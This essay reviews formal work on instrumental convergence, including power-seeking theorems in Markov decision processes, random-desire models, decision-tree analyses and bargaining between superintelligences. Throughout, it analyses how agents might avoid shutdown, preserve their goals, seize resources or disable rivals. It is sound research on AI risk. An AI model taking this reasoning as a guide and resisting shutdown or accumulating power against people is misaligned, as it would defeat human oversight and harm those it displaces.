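Now suppose that somebody lives in the second region and has arranged its bits to spell out a poem. The agent destroys the poem at all three weights, burning it when the weight is 0 or 0.2 and overwriting it with 1s when the weight is 2. So the inhabitants need a powerful agent to care about something close to what they care about, not just to care a lot about their region.

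### Trading against taking

Hall, Waser and others had argued that trade and cooperation are themselves convergent instrumental goals, so powerful AIs would behave ethically. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that an agent in their model will trade only while trade gains it more than force or other means would. In the earlier example, A gained 30 paperclips by buying a manufacturing process from B. A would make that deal only if seizing B's property would gain it fewer than 30, after accounting for the resources used in the seizure.

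They think a superintelligence facing humans would often have some drastic action available that yields far more than trade, such as covering the biosphere with robotic laboratories. Two superintelligences of similar strength might each lose more by fighting than they gained. In that case, the model implies that they would trade, and Waser's conclusion would hold for as long as the balance of strength lasted.

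The theorems predict that the agent will do something in region i that gives it new resources, but they do not distinguish between buying steel and stealing it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that plentiful resources elsewhere would not give a superintelligence a reason to spare an inhabited region, since it could mine the asteroids and the Earth too. Its decision would depend on whether stripping the Earth would yield more resources than it used. They think it would, since each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds on average about 100 million joules in plants and other living matter. This seems right for a region that cannot defend itself. But another superintelligence could make its region much less worthwhile to take, perhaps by threatening to destroy the resources before it lost them.

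The model can't properly represent such a defender. As they acknowledge, it covers other agents only if the main agent can somehow predict the results of its actions in each region, whoever lives there. Regions also affect one another only through the main agent's resources, so a rival in region i can make the steel there harder to get but can never invade region j. The model therefore leaves out one of the main reasons an agent might fear a rival's growth.

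A commenter on *Walkthrough of 'Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals'* objected to its author's claim that the convergence hypothesis had been proven. The commenter argued that the hypothesis is not a mathematical fact and so cannot be proven, and that one can only build toy models in which convergence happens, then ask how much the result depends on the details and how closely the model resembles reality. The commenter expected convergence to appear in a wide range of toy models.

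Benson-Tilsen and Soares explicitly built resources into their model, defining them as things that can only add to what the agent can do. Their argument would be more convincing if something like the pursuit of resources emerged from a model that did not include them.

### A measure of power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) built such a theory in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which they presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021. They use a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state, which depends only on the present state and the agent's action.

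A reward function R gives each state a number and represents the agent's goal. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected total reward, where a reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and a patient agent has a γ close to 1.

Turner and colleagues use optimal policies to represent highly intelligent behaviour. They keep the environment fixed, vary the reward function, and ask what the optimal policies have in common. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it with this formula:

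POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)].

s is the agent's present state, and D is a probability distribution over the reward functions it might have. V*_R(s, γ) is the highest expected total discounted reward the agent could get from s if its reward function were R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer change. E is the average over reward functions drawn from D. The later rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ / (1 − γ), and the fraction at the front divides by that sum. POWER is therefore the reward per step that the agent could get from now on, averaged over the goals it might have.

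Suppose D gives every state an independent reward, uniform between 0 and 1. If the agent can never leave its state, its POWER is 1/2, the average reward. If it can either stay or move permanently to one other state, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards. If it must always return from the other state on the next step, so it can be there at most every second step, its POWER is between these values, at about 0.59 when γ is 0.9.

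### Three end states against one

Now the agent faces a fork. One branch leads to three end states and the other to one, and the agent stays forever in the end state it chooses. The rewards are again independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

Each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of them are in the larger branch, so a very patient agent takes that branch for three quarters of its possible goals. An agent with a γ of 0 cares only about the next state, so each branch is best for half of its possible goals.

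One can also ask how good the best end state in each branch is likely to be. The best of the three rewards in the larger branch is below x only if all three are, which has probability x³. Its probability density is therefore 3x², and its average is

∫₀¹ x × 3x² dx = 3/4.

The average reward in the smaller branch is 1/2. These two averages are the agent's POWER once it has entered each branch. The larger branch's chance of containing the best state and its average best reward are both 3/4 because the rewards are uniform, so the chance that the lone state's reward falls below any value m is m. With another distribution, the chance of containing the best state would still be 3/4, but the average best reward could differ.

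At the fork, with all four end states open, the average best reward is 4/5. If somebody closes the larger branch, this falls to 1/2, a loss of 0.3. If they close the smaller branch, it falls only to 3/4, a loss of 0.05. So before we know anything about the agent's goal, we should expect it to lose six times as much if the larger branch is closed as it would if the smaller one were.

### Counting goals by swapping rewards

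These numbers depend on D. If D contained only the goal of being in the lone end state, the smaller branch would give the agent more POWER than the larger one. Turner and colleagues used symmetry to get a result that didn't rest on a guess about which goals are likely.

They take any reward function and shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way. They call the resulting set of reward functions its orbit. At the fork, the four end states might have rewards of 10, 5, 2 and 0, which can be assigned in 24 ways. The lone state gets the 10 in 6 of them, and a state in the larger branch gets it in the other 18.

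The general proof swaps rewards instead of counting. If the lone state is strictly best under some reward function, swapping its reward with that of one fixed state in the larger branch makes the larger branch best. Repeating the swap restores the original, so no two reward functions become the same one. In every orbit, then, at least as many reward functions favour the larger branch as favour the smaller. The 2021 theorem guarantees only this, although the count at the fork gives three to one.

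The swap works only if the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller, meaning that some relabelling of the states turns the smaller set into part of the larger. Having more options is not enough. Suppose one branch leads to X for certain, and the other offers two gambles between Y and Z, one with a 70% chance of Y and the other with a 70% chance of Z. If the rewards are 10, 9 and 0 in some order, X is the better choice whenever it gets the 10 or the 9, because the best gamble is then worth at most 7. This happens in four of the six arrangements, even though the other branch has twice as many options.

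Where the condition holds, Turner and colleagues prove that agents concerned with their long-run average reward tend to end up in the larger set of lasting outcomes. They apply this to a situation in Pac-Man where, if Pac-Man turns left, a ghost kills him and the game stops in a single final state. If he survives, he can still reach thousands of lasting outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even though most of them are nothing like the game's own scoring.

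The same reasoning applies to an agent that someone might switch off, because shutdown is a state it can't leave. The reasoning also implies that, for most goals, a robot will not want to stand forever in the exact centre of a room. But unlike shutdown, the centre is somewhere the robot can pass through on its way elsewhere.

The action that leads to more POWER isn't always the best one for most goals. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The second action is optimal for two thirds of reward functions, because passing through the state with more POWER is a detour for most goals. This can happen because POWER averages how well an agent could do across all goals, whereas the swapping argument counts how many goals favour an action.

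They also define a version of POWER for agents that don't know the best policy, which shows the value of competence. One of their examples has five possible end states and uniformly distributed rewards. An agent that wanders at random has a POWER of 1/2. If it learns how to reach three of the end states and picks the best, its POWER is 3/4, and if it learns to reach all five, its POWER is 5/6. This is a formal counterpart to cognitive enhancement in Bostrom's list, because the agent becomes better able to serve almost any goal without any change in the world.

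Turner and colleagues warn that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. The theorems cover optimal agents that can see the whole state of a finite world, and no real agent is likely to meet those conditions. Designers also try to specify good reward functions rather than shuffling rewards among states, so a goal that is rare in its orbit could be common in practice.

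### Agents that are not optimal, and agents shaped by training

Real systems are rarely optimal, and a system trained with rewards doesn't necessarily go on to pursue them. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, therefore replace the optimal agent with any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a utility function, and makes a choice. Their argument requires the procedure to be retargetable, meaning that changing the parameter can redirect the choice.

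Suppose Pac-Man can end up with a ghost, a cherry or an apple, and his utilities for them are 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six orders, and the ghost is best in two of them. Swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's or the apple's in each of these two gives all four orders in which he prefers a fruit. Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version. If every parameter setting that leads to outcome set A has n variants that lead to set B, and these variants never overlap, then at least n times as many settings in each orbit favour B as favour A. At the fork n is 3, so the theorem now gives the full ratio of three to one.

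Even an agent that always chose the outcome with the lowest utility would show this tendency, because swapping two utilities redirects its choice too. The tendency therefore has little to do with being good at maximising. The result covers every procedure whose choices depend only on the outcomes' expected utilities, but not one that heads for the ghost whatever its parameters are.

Turner and Tadepalli also discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects treasure. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so most goals for the final screen require the player to leave. But DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm, explores too poorly to learn a way out of the first room, so no change of reward can send it elsewhere. An algorithm that explores better will leave if the reward for a sword in another room is higher than the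 reward for the key in the first. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms are generally more retargetable. If so, the tendency to seek power should become stronger as systems become more capable.

Training does not produce goals at random, however. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider only the goals that fit how the agent behaved in training. Their example is the video game CoinRun, in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" fit the agent's behaviour. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

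Krakovna and Kramar then place a trained agent in an unfamiliar situation where it can shut down or carry on. During training, the agent never visited any of the states it can now reach, so swapping their rewards gives another goal that fits its training equally well. If shutdown is best under one goal, we can get a new goal by swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can visit repeatedly. A patient agent with the new goal will carry on, because it can collect the large reward many times instead of once. If there are n such states, at least n / (n + 1) of the goals in each orbit favour carrying on, which is at least 75% for three states and 99% for 99.

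This result assumes that the agent learns a goal at all, that it is patient, that no reward is negative, and that the agent cannot reach any of the states from its training. It also assumes that every goal compatible with the training is equally likely. I find that the hardest assumption to accept, since training may well favour some compatible goals over others, such as simpler ones. If the assumption holds, two agents with the same training could learn different goals and both avoid shutdown.

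Turner later became much more critical of his own theory. In a May 2023 note on *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his informal account of the theory, he called it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward does in training. Philosophers have also asked how much such theorems imply about real systems, for example in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) and Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

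### The other agent as part of the scenery

The ghosts that hunt Pac-Man are, in one sense, other agents. They fit into a Markov decision process because they move by fixed rules, which determine the probability of each outcome given the state of the game and Pac-Man's move. A superintelligent B would fit into A's decision process in the same way if it responded to events by a fixed rule. If B instead studied A's policy and revised its own policy to exploit A's, A would no longer face a single set of probabilities, and the theorems would not apply.

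Even if B's rule is fixed, the theorems only compare A's options within one environment. Whether A should welcome a more capable B depends on how an environment with a weaker B compares to one with a stronger B. At the fork, a stronger B might block the larger branch, which would lower A's average best reward from 4/5 to 1/2, or it might build a road to a fifth end state, which would raise the average to 5/6. The theorems hold in both cases, since A tends to prefer the larger set of options in each, but they don't show which case a stronger B would bring about.

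Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents in the environment. But they say they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why seeking POWER disempowers others. Later researchers extended POWER to settings with several agents to study this.

The fork shows why the answer doesn't follow from convergence alone. Suppose A and B both stand there, with goals drawn independently from the same uniform distribution. The probability that both want to enter the larger branch is 3/4 × 3/4, or about 56%, but the probability that both want the same end state is only 25%. If the larger branch has room for two, they will often both enter it and then go to different end states without getting in each other's way. If it has room for only one, the same pair of goals makes them rivals. The formula for A's POWER averages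 over A's possible goals and doesn't include B's success at its own goals, so B can affect A's POWER only by changing what A can reach.

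## What the proofs establish about superintelligences, 2023 to 2026

In simple models, most goals favour resources and open options, at least on some ways of counting goals. From 2023, several philosophers asked how far this result helps predict what a superintelligence would do. One difficulty is that something can be worth having without being worth pursuing. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, observes that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he might well fail. Bostrom's convergence thesis moves from the claim that something is worth having to the claim that it is worth pursuing.

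Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire wealth at little cost. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the costs are low is assuming something about its desires. He is right about costs such as disliking the work, but his answer is less convincing for time and energy, since a more capable agent needs less of both to get the same amount of steel, whatever it wants the steel for.

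### Desires drawn at random

Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. She likes each "world", a complete way things might turn out, to a degree that can be given as a number. He assumes that our estimate of how much she likes a world is the same for every world, that she is as likely to like a world more than we expect as to like it less by the same amount, and that learning how much she likes one world tells us nothing about the others. He then describes a decision and asks which choice would maximise her expected utility.

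Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two options. Every set of desires she might have has an equally probable mirror image, in which each world is as far below the average as it was above, or the reverse. This mirror image reverses her preference between the two options. She is therefore as likely to prefer a plan that destroys her as one that keeps her alive, and as likely to prefer a plan to leave steel alone as one to acquire it.

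The usual argument for survival is that an agent that wants paperclips can't make them if it is dead. But Sia might equally want a world in which she no longer exists. She might also care about what she does, not just what results from it. Turner and colleagues attached rewards to states, so their agent can't care how it reached one. Gallow thinks this omission matters, because an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi might prefer not to stop calculating to repurpose humanity's atoms.

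With three or more options, some can be more likely than others. Suppose that one act leads to a single world for certain, while two others each lead to a fair coin toss between two worlds. The coin toss averages two random numbers, so its expected utility tends to be closer to the middle. The certain act is more likely to be the best of the three, and also more likely to be the worst. If Sia's desires follow a normal distribution, the spread in the expected utility of an act A is proportional to

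‖P_A‖ = √(Σ P_A(W)²),

where P_A(W) is the probability of world W if she does A. This is 1 for the certain act and about 0.71 for each coin toss. The certain act then has about a 37% chance of being best, and each coin toss about 32%. Gallow calls this a bias towards leaving less up to chance. It can never make a particular plan more likely than not, because Sia has only a 50% chance of preferring that plan to any one of its rivals.

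He also finds a bias towards preserving desires. Suppose that Sia will later choose between a and b. If she keeps her present desires, she will choose the one she now prefers, but if she adopts certain new desires, she will choose a. So she compares the world where she changes and gets a with the better of the two worlds where she doesn't change. If the strength of her desire for each of these three worlds is drawn from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so she keeps her desires with probability 2/3.

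The same reasoning favours keeping later choices open. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for a different prize tomorrow. If there are ten prizes, the first has a 10% chance of being her favourite, so there is a 90% chance that she waits.

This isn't a bias towards survival, as Gallow shows with a game of Russian roulette. In each round, Sia can stop playing and live, or pull the trigger, with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again, for at most ten rounds. She has 11 plans, one for each number of times she might mean to pull the trigger, from zero to ten. If each plan is equally likely to suit her best, the probability that she starts by pulling the trigger is 10/11, although an agent that means to play all ten rounds has only a 16% chance of surviving them. The bias towards leaving less to chance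 would reduce the 10/11, since stopping immediately is the plan with the most predictable outcome.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes even the claim that rationality requires an agent to preserve its desires. It argues that an agent that gives up a goal does not thereby neglect the means to any goal it has. This may be right about what rationality requires, but Gallow's calculation concerns a choice that Sia makes before her desires change, when she still judges both futures by the old ones.

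### Whole plans and first steps

The even odds apply when comparing one complete plan with another. A commenter on Gallow's 2023 draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, objected that convergence is about first steps. Nearly all the best plans could begin with better technology, even if any particular plan that begins this way had only an even chance of beating any particular plan that doesn't.

Suppose an agent has 11 days and a large stock of paperclips. Each day it can make a paperclip, destroy one or improve its machinery. The first improvement multiplies the effect of its later actions by ten, and further improvements do nothing. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible will improve its machinery on the first day and then make 100 paperclips, compared with 11 without the improvement. An agent that wants as few as possible will also improve its machinery first, and then destroy 100.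 These agents have mirror-image desires and take the same first step, so Gallow's even odds are compatible with convergence.

But under his other assumptions, this example no longer shows convergence. If how much Sia likes one sequence of actions is independent of how much she likes any other, each sequence is equally likely to be her favourite. A third of the sequences begin with an improvement, so she starts with one a third of the time, no more often than she starts by making a paperclip or by destroying one.

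The disagreement is therefore mostly about independence. Other commenters objected that agents tend to value similar worlds similarly. An agent that is delighted by a world with 100 paperclips probably won't be appalled by one with 101, or by one where it made the same 100 in a different order. If the values it assigns to different worlds are independent, such abrupt changes are common, and better machinery is of little general use to an agent that cares this much about the exact route. Gallow said that he had chosen the most natural distribution he could think of, and that anyone who objected should propose another.

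That demand is reasonable, and his critics have found it hard to meet. One commenter thought the only non-arbitrary distribution was the one that real training methods produce, and that it was far from obvious that this one would be dangerous. Turner and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a distribution by counting the ways of shuffling rewards among states, but using those counts to predict anything also needs a justification.

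Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that counting the ways to shuffle an agent's values among its options shows how the agent is likely to act. He supposes that he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a person who would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become that person. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, many more of the shuffles favour a crime, but he is hardly any more likely to commit one.

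This is a good objection to treating shuffled goals as equally probable. It is strongest when an agent's makers had some success in giving it the goals they intended. It is weaker when the agent's goals arose by accident, though even then the shuffles need not be equally probable. Rejecting that assumption also doesn't rule out convergence. If training reliably produced superintelligences that wanted either paperclips or staples, all of them would want metal, and we could predict that without a theorem about random goals.

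### Having a reason and having the best reason

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks how an agent's goals give it reasons to act. He restates Bostrom's argument as follows:

1. A superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to acquire extreme levels of physical resources if and only if doing so promotes one of its goals.
2. Almost whatever its goals, doing so promotes them.
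3. So, almost whatever its goals, it has an instrumental reason to do so.

The argument is valid, and nearly everyone accepts something like the first premise. Sharadin challenges the second, which depends on what it means to promote a goal. Philosophers have offered probabilistic accounts, on which an act promotes a goal by making its achievement more likely, and accounts based on how well the act fits the goal. He argues that neither kind supports the premise, and that we needn't be frightened by the argument unless someone produces an account that does.

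On the probabilistic account, whether an act promotes a goal depends on what we compare it with. Suppose that Sia wants only to deliver a quart of milk within the hour. The milk has a 50% chance of arriving on time if she does nothing, 99% if she goes straight to the shop, and 90% if she takes control of the city's roads first. Taking control of the roads promotes her goal compared with doing nothing, but not compared with going straight to the shop. Even if we compare it with doing nothing and conclude that Sia has a reason to seize the roads, she will go straight to the shop because that gives her the best chance of success.

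A defender of convergence can answer that the argument does not need the concept of promotion. An agent that maximises expected utility compares its options, and we can predict its choice without deciding what counts as a reason. That seems right, but the second premise must then be that acquiring extreme levels of resources is the best available option for almost any goal, which is much harder to establish than that it would help.

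Sharadin points out that other philosophers have drawn more optimistic conclusions from the idea that agents with different goals need some of the same means. On a common reading of Kant, limited agents will sometimes need help whatever their goals, so each has a reason to want a world in which people help one another. John Rawls based part of his theory of justice on "primary goods", which people would want whatever their idea of a good life.

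Neither argument transfers easily to superintelligences. Kant's depends on the agents' limitations, and a superintelligence might rarely need help. Rawls has people choose principles of justice behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their place in society, but two superintelligences dividing up a galaxy would both know which of them is stronger. Both arguments need a further assumption about the agents' relationship to get from common means to cooperation.

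### Several ways to have more power

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* partly defends convergence against Gallow and against Thorstad's earlier work. It uses decision trees, which combine an agent's series of choices with chance events. Each strategy leads to a lottery, which assigns a probability to each final outcome. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

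Tarsney also draws utility functions at random, but assumes less about their distribution. The distribution must not favour any outcome over another or rule out any region of possible utility functions, and the agent must not value all outcomes equally. He doesn't assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent.

He then distinguishes three strengths of convergence. Given a choice between two positions, a random agent might be at least as likely to choose the more powerful one as the other (weak), more likely to choose it (strict), or choose it with probability 1 (absolute). Which of these holds depends on what "wider" means.

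| A position gives more power than another if its range of lotteries | Convergence |
|---|---|
| contains the other's range and something more | Strict |
| contains the other's range with room to spare in every direction | Absolute |
| contains the other's range and something more, once we relabel the outcomes | Weak |
| contains the other's range with room to spare in every direction, once we relabel the outcomes | Strict |

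An agent with more options can always do at least as well, so these results may look trivial. Gallow had complained that some definitions of power make its value a tautology, and he compared the usefulness of power that requires no sacrifice to that of birthday candles that require none. Tarsney replies that his results also show when an agent will give something up for power. If a position offers room to spare in every direction, any agent that isn't indifferent to everything will accept some small risk of a worse outcome to reach it.

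The case for survival is stronger in Tarsney's model than in Gallow's. A destroyed agent can get only one lottery, the one that follows if it does nothing from now on. Tarsney assumes that a surviving agent could get the same lottery by staying idle, and could usually get others too. Gallow allows Sia to treat being dead and being idle as different worlds, and to prefer either. The two results are therefore compatible, and which is more useful depends on whether real agents care about being alive apart from what they can do while alive. Tarsney makes similar arguments for gathering information, which an agent can always ignore, and more tentatively for general resources such as energy.

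Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and his definitions may not rank the options in such cases. He proves that no complete ranking could solve this without further assumptions about goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and two positions. In the first, the agent can eliminate one outcome, leaving the other three with a chance of 1/3 each. In the second, it can raise one outcome's chance to 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each.

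An agent that is easy to please might value three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. In the first position it eliminates the bad outcome and gets an expected utility of 1, compared with 5/6 in the second. An agent that is hard to please might value one outcome at 1 and the others at 0. It gets 1/3 in the first position and 1/2 in the second. Tarsney's assumptions allow distributions in which almost every agent is easy to please, and others in which almost every agent is hard to please. So we can't say which position a random agent will probably choose until we know more about where its goals came from.

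The example also suggests that two superintelligences needn't compete for the same kind of power. If one only wants to prevent a particular outcome and the other only wants to bring about a different one, giving the first a veto over the outcome it opposes and the second control over everything else would satisfy both completely.

An agent's attraction to near-absolute power is easier to predict. An agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome with certainty, so no other position is better for it, whatever it wants. Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Absolute power would raise the expected utility of the hard-to-please agent above from 1/2 to 1. If a failed attempt to seize it would leave the agent with 0, the agent would try whenever the chance of success was above 50%. The easy-to-please agent with a veto already has a utility of 1, so it would not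 take any risk to gain absolute power.

Tarsney concludes that convergence may predict relatively little in a world of many powerful agents, where none can hope for absolute power and trying to gain power is usually risky. Several well-matched superintelligences would be in this situation. If one pulled far ahead, his results would be more useful for predicting what it would do.

### From open options to disempowering others

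Tarsney leaves open whether an agent that seeks power will try to take it from others, because power in his sense can be shared. In his example, friends ordering a pizza are so deferential that if any one of them suggested a topping, the others would agree, so each has absolute power over the pizza. He expects power to be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer, as would be true of most pairs of superintelligences.

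Thorstad (2026) argues that the power-seeking theorems don't show that agents will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, which is a stronger claim than that they will pursue power. As an example, he says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

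He grants that agents may value open options, but draws on Gallow's suggestion that disempowering others could close some options, because other agents tend to force more decisions on Sia. Gallow also considers the bias towards predictability. A world without other agents might be more predictable, as one commenter on his draft argued. But a plan to eliminate them could depend on their responses, which might be unpredictable. Gallow doesn't know which effect would be larger.

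The fork with four end states makes it possible to test the step from open options to disempowering others. B could lower A's average best reward by 3/10 by closing the larger branch, or raise it by 1/30 by building a road to a fifth end state. Suppose that B will do one or the other before A chooses. If the chance that B closes the branch is q, then B's presence changes A's average best reward by

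(1 − q) × 1/30 − q × 3/10,

which is zero when q is 10%. Below that, A has reason to protect B for the sake of its own options. Above it, A has reason to disable B if it can do so cheaply enough. At 20%, for example, B's presence costs A about 0.033, so A would leave B alone if disabling it cost 0.05.

Thorstad is therefore right that a preference for open options does not imply a preference for disempowering others. But in this example a modest threat is enough to produce that preference, because B can destroy much more of what A wants than it can add. Disabling a superintelligent rival would presumably be far harder than disabling humans, but the rival could also do far more damage if left alone.

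Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that nation-states seek power but don't obliterate all their competitors perhaps because they place at least a modest value on the welfare of people elsewhere. This may explain some of their restraint, but states also face armies, and conquest is expensive. As in the earlier contest for matter, a modest concern for others protects them only if the attacker would lose something by attacking or gets diminishing returns from its other goals.

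Thorstad also tries to turn the counting argument against itself. The theorems predict that most agents will avoid shutdown. He imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorems imply that most goals favour going there. If we accept this, the danger has an easy remedy. If we instead say that a sophisticated agent would see all the Dreamland states as much the same, Thorstad argues that we can't infer much from the fact that shutdown is a single state.

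Neither option seems as damaging as he suggests. A real agent that loved counting sheep would need a computer to do it on, and might want to defend the computer and build more. The model excludes this by cutting Dreamland off from everything else. For the second option, suppose Dreamland has 97 states and there are three outside, with independent rewards from the same distribution. A very patient agent's favourite state is in Dreamland 97% of the time. If all the Dreamland states are equivalent and count as one, this falls to 25%, and most agents stay outside. So the counting argument can still work, but only with an account of which states an agent would treat as similar, which again depends on the distribution of goals.

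### The convergent values that remain

Keeping options open is the behaviour most plausibly consistent with all four analyses. Gallow's model produces it, Tarsney's results support it when one set of options contains another, and Thorstad accepts that agents might value and sometimes pursue it. Sharadin's objection is to extreme acquisition, so an agent could still keep a useful option when doing so requires little sacrifice. But this is only a tendency, and an agent may give up many options to get the one it wants.

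The evidence that superintelligences would preserve their desires is weaker. Gallow finds this tendency in many decisions, but Tarsney assumes that his agents' utilities won't change, so his results don't test it. Tarsney's model supports the pursuit of survival, information and resources, but Gallow's doesn't. The bias towards leaving less to chance depends on how Gallow samples desires, and has no counterpart in Tarsney's theorems.

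Both leading candidates are agent-relative and refer to no other agent. A's wish to keep its own options open gives it no reason to want a staple maker to have options.

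## Agents that bargain, merge their goals or rewrite them, from 2017

An agreement could give one agent a reason to want another's success, even if their goals have nothing in common. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared two ways for AIs to cooperate. They can trade, as companies do, but must then bargain over each deal and check that the other side keeps to it. Or they can build a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, and give it all their information and property. Each AI needs to check the new one only once, during construction, which Dai thought much easier than finding out what code an existing AI is running. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

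If a paperclip maker and a staple maker did this, each would want the third AI to be as capable as possible. But they would first have to agree on the weights, and each would need some assurance that the other was not cheating.

### A successor that serves two goals

The weighted average has a justification from economics. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave a theorem about ranking outcomes on behalf of a group. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out its conditions:

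- Each member's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The group's ranking obeys them too.
- If every member finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does the group's ranking, and if any of them also finds it strictly better, the group's ranking puts it strictly higher.

The group's ranking is then the same as that of an agent that maximises a weighted sum of the members' utilities. With two members, this is

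U = w_A × U_A + w_B × U_B.

A graph of expected paperclips against expected staples shows why. Each plan open to the successor is a point on the graph. The successor can also choose between plans at random, so the points fill a region with no dents in its edge. A plan is Pareto-optimal if no other plan is better for one party without being worse for the other. Such a plan lies on the region's outer edge. A straight line touches the edge at that point, and the slope of the line gives the weights.

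Both parties can prefer maximising a sum to dividing the matter when they sign, even though the sum can look less fair and leave one of them with nothing. Suppose the successor has 100 units of matter, gives a paperclip and a staple equal weight, and will soon discover a process that doubles the output of one or the other, with equal probability. It will put all 100 units into whichever product the process doubles, so A has an even chance of 200 paperclips or none, an expected utility of 100. If the parties had reserved 50 units for each product, A would have an even chance of 100 paperclips or 50, an average of 75. The other party has the same odds for staples.

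The theorem does not determine the weights. Multiplying an agent's utility function by ten does not change its choices, so "equal weight" has no meaning until the parties agree on a scale, such as counting one paperclip as equal to one staple. Harsanyi's critics disputed whether his utilities measure people's well-being. Two superintelligences could ignore that question, since each would want the weights that best served its own goal.

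### When the parties disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's formula also requires the parties to agree on how likely each outcome is. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) worked out what two parties with different beliefs should want from a machine that acts for both.

In his example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, each of whom values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer to bet on the colour, although neither cares about the colour itself.

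*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) uses the same example to show that fixed weights fail. If Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot cuts the cake in half whatever its colour. Dai had suggested averaging the parties' beliefs as well as their goals. A robot that did this with equal weights would think red and green equally likely and also cut the cake in half, so both parties would do worse than with the bet.

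Critch proved that a Pareto-optimal machine must judge each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs, and must give more weight over time to whoever better predicted what it observes. After the machine has made observations o, the ratio of A's weight to B's is

(w_A × P_A(o)) / (w_B × P_B(o)),

where P_A(o) is the probability A gave in advance to those observations, given the machine's actions. If the parties share the same beliefs, the probabilities cancel and the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's formula.

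The shift can be very large. Suppose A gives an 80% chance to each of ten independent discoveries, and B gives each a 40% chance. If the weights start equal and the successor makes all ten discoveries, A's goal ends up with 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight of B's. B would have accepted the terms because it expected its own forecasts to be better. Critch remarks that the shift might feel like finding the answer to a moral question to a person who worked this way. Two parties could therefore seem to have discovered a moral truth together when one of them had only made more accurate forecasts.

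The result assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If B has evidence that A hasn't seen, A will want to see it, and Critch suggests that A might give up some of its weight in exchange.

### A war over 100 units

Critch points out that a machine that served only A would also be Pareto-optimal, but B would never agree to build it. The terms B will accept depend on what B can expect without an agreement.

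Suppose A and B again compete for 100 units of matter. A war would destroy 40 units, and each side has an even chance of winning the remaining 60, so each expects 30. If they instead build a successor that serves both goals equally, it can make 50 paperclips and 50 staples, which gives each side 20 more than it would expect from war.

Equal weights alone do not ensure this result, because 100 paperclips and no staples would give the successor the same total. Critch suggests adjusting the utility functions slightly to break such ties. If each extra paperclip or staple counts for a little less than the one before, the successor will make 50 of each.

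Any division that gives each side more than 30 is better for both than war. If A is much stronger, though, it may refuse an equal division. With a 90% chance of winning, A expects 54 from war and B expects 6. Peace still saves 40 units, and if they share this saving equally, A gets 74 and B gets 26.

| A's chance of winning | A expects from war | B expects from war | A's share, with the saving split equally |
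|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| 75% | 45 | 15 | 65 |
| 90% | 54 | 6 | 74 |
| 100% | 60 | 0 | 80 |

B gets 20 units even when it is certain to lose, because its resistance would still destroy resources. If A could win without destroying anything, peace would save nothing, and A would have no reason to give B's goal any weight. So a superintelligence can't count on a merger to protect its goal from a rival that is far ahead.

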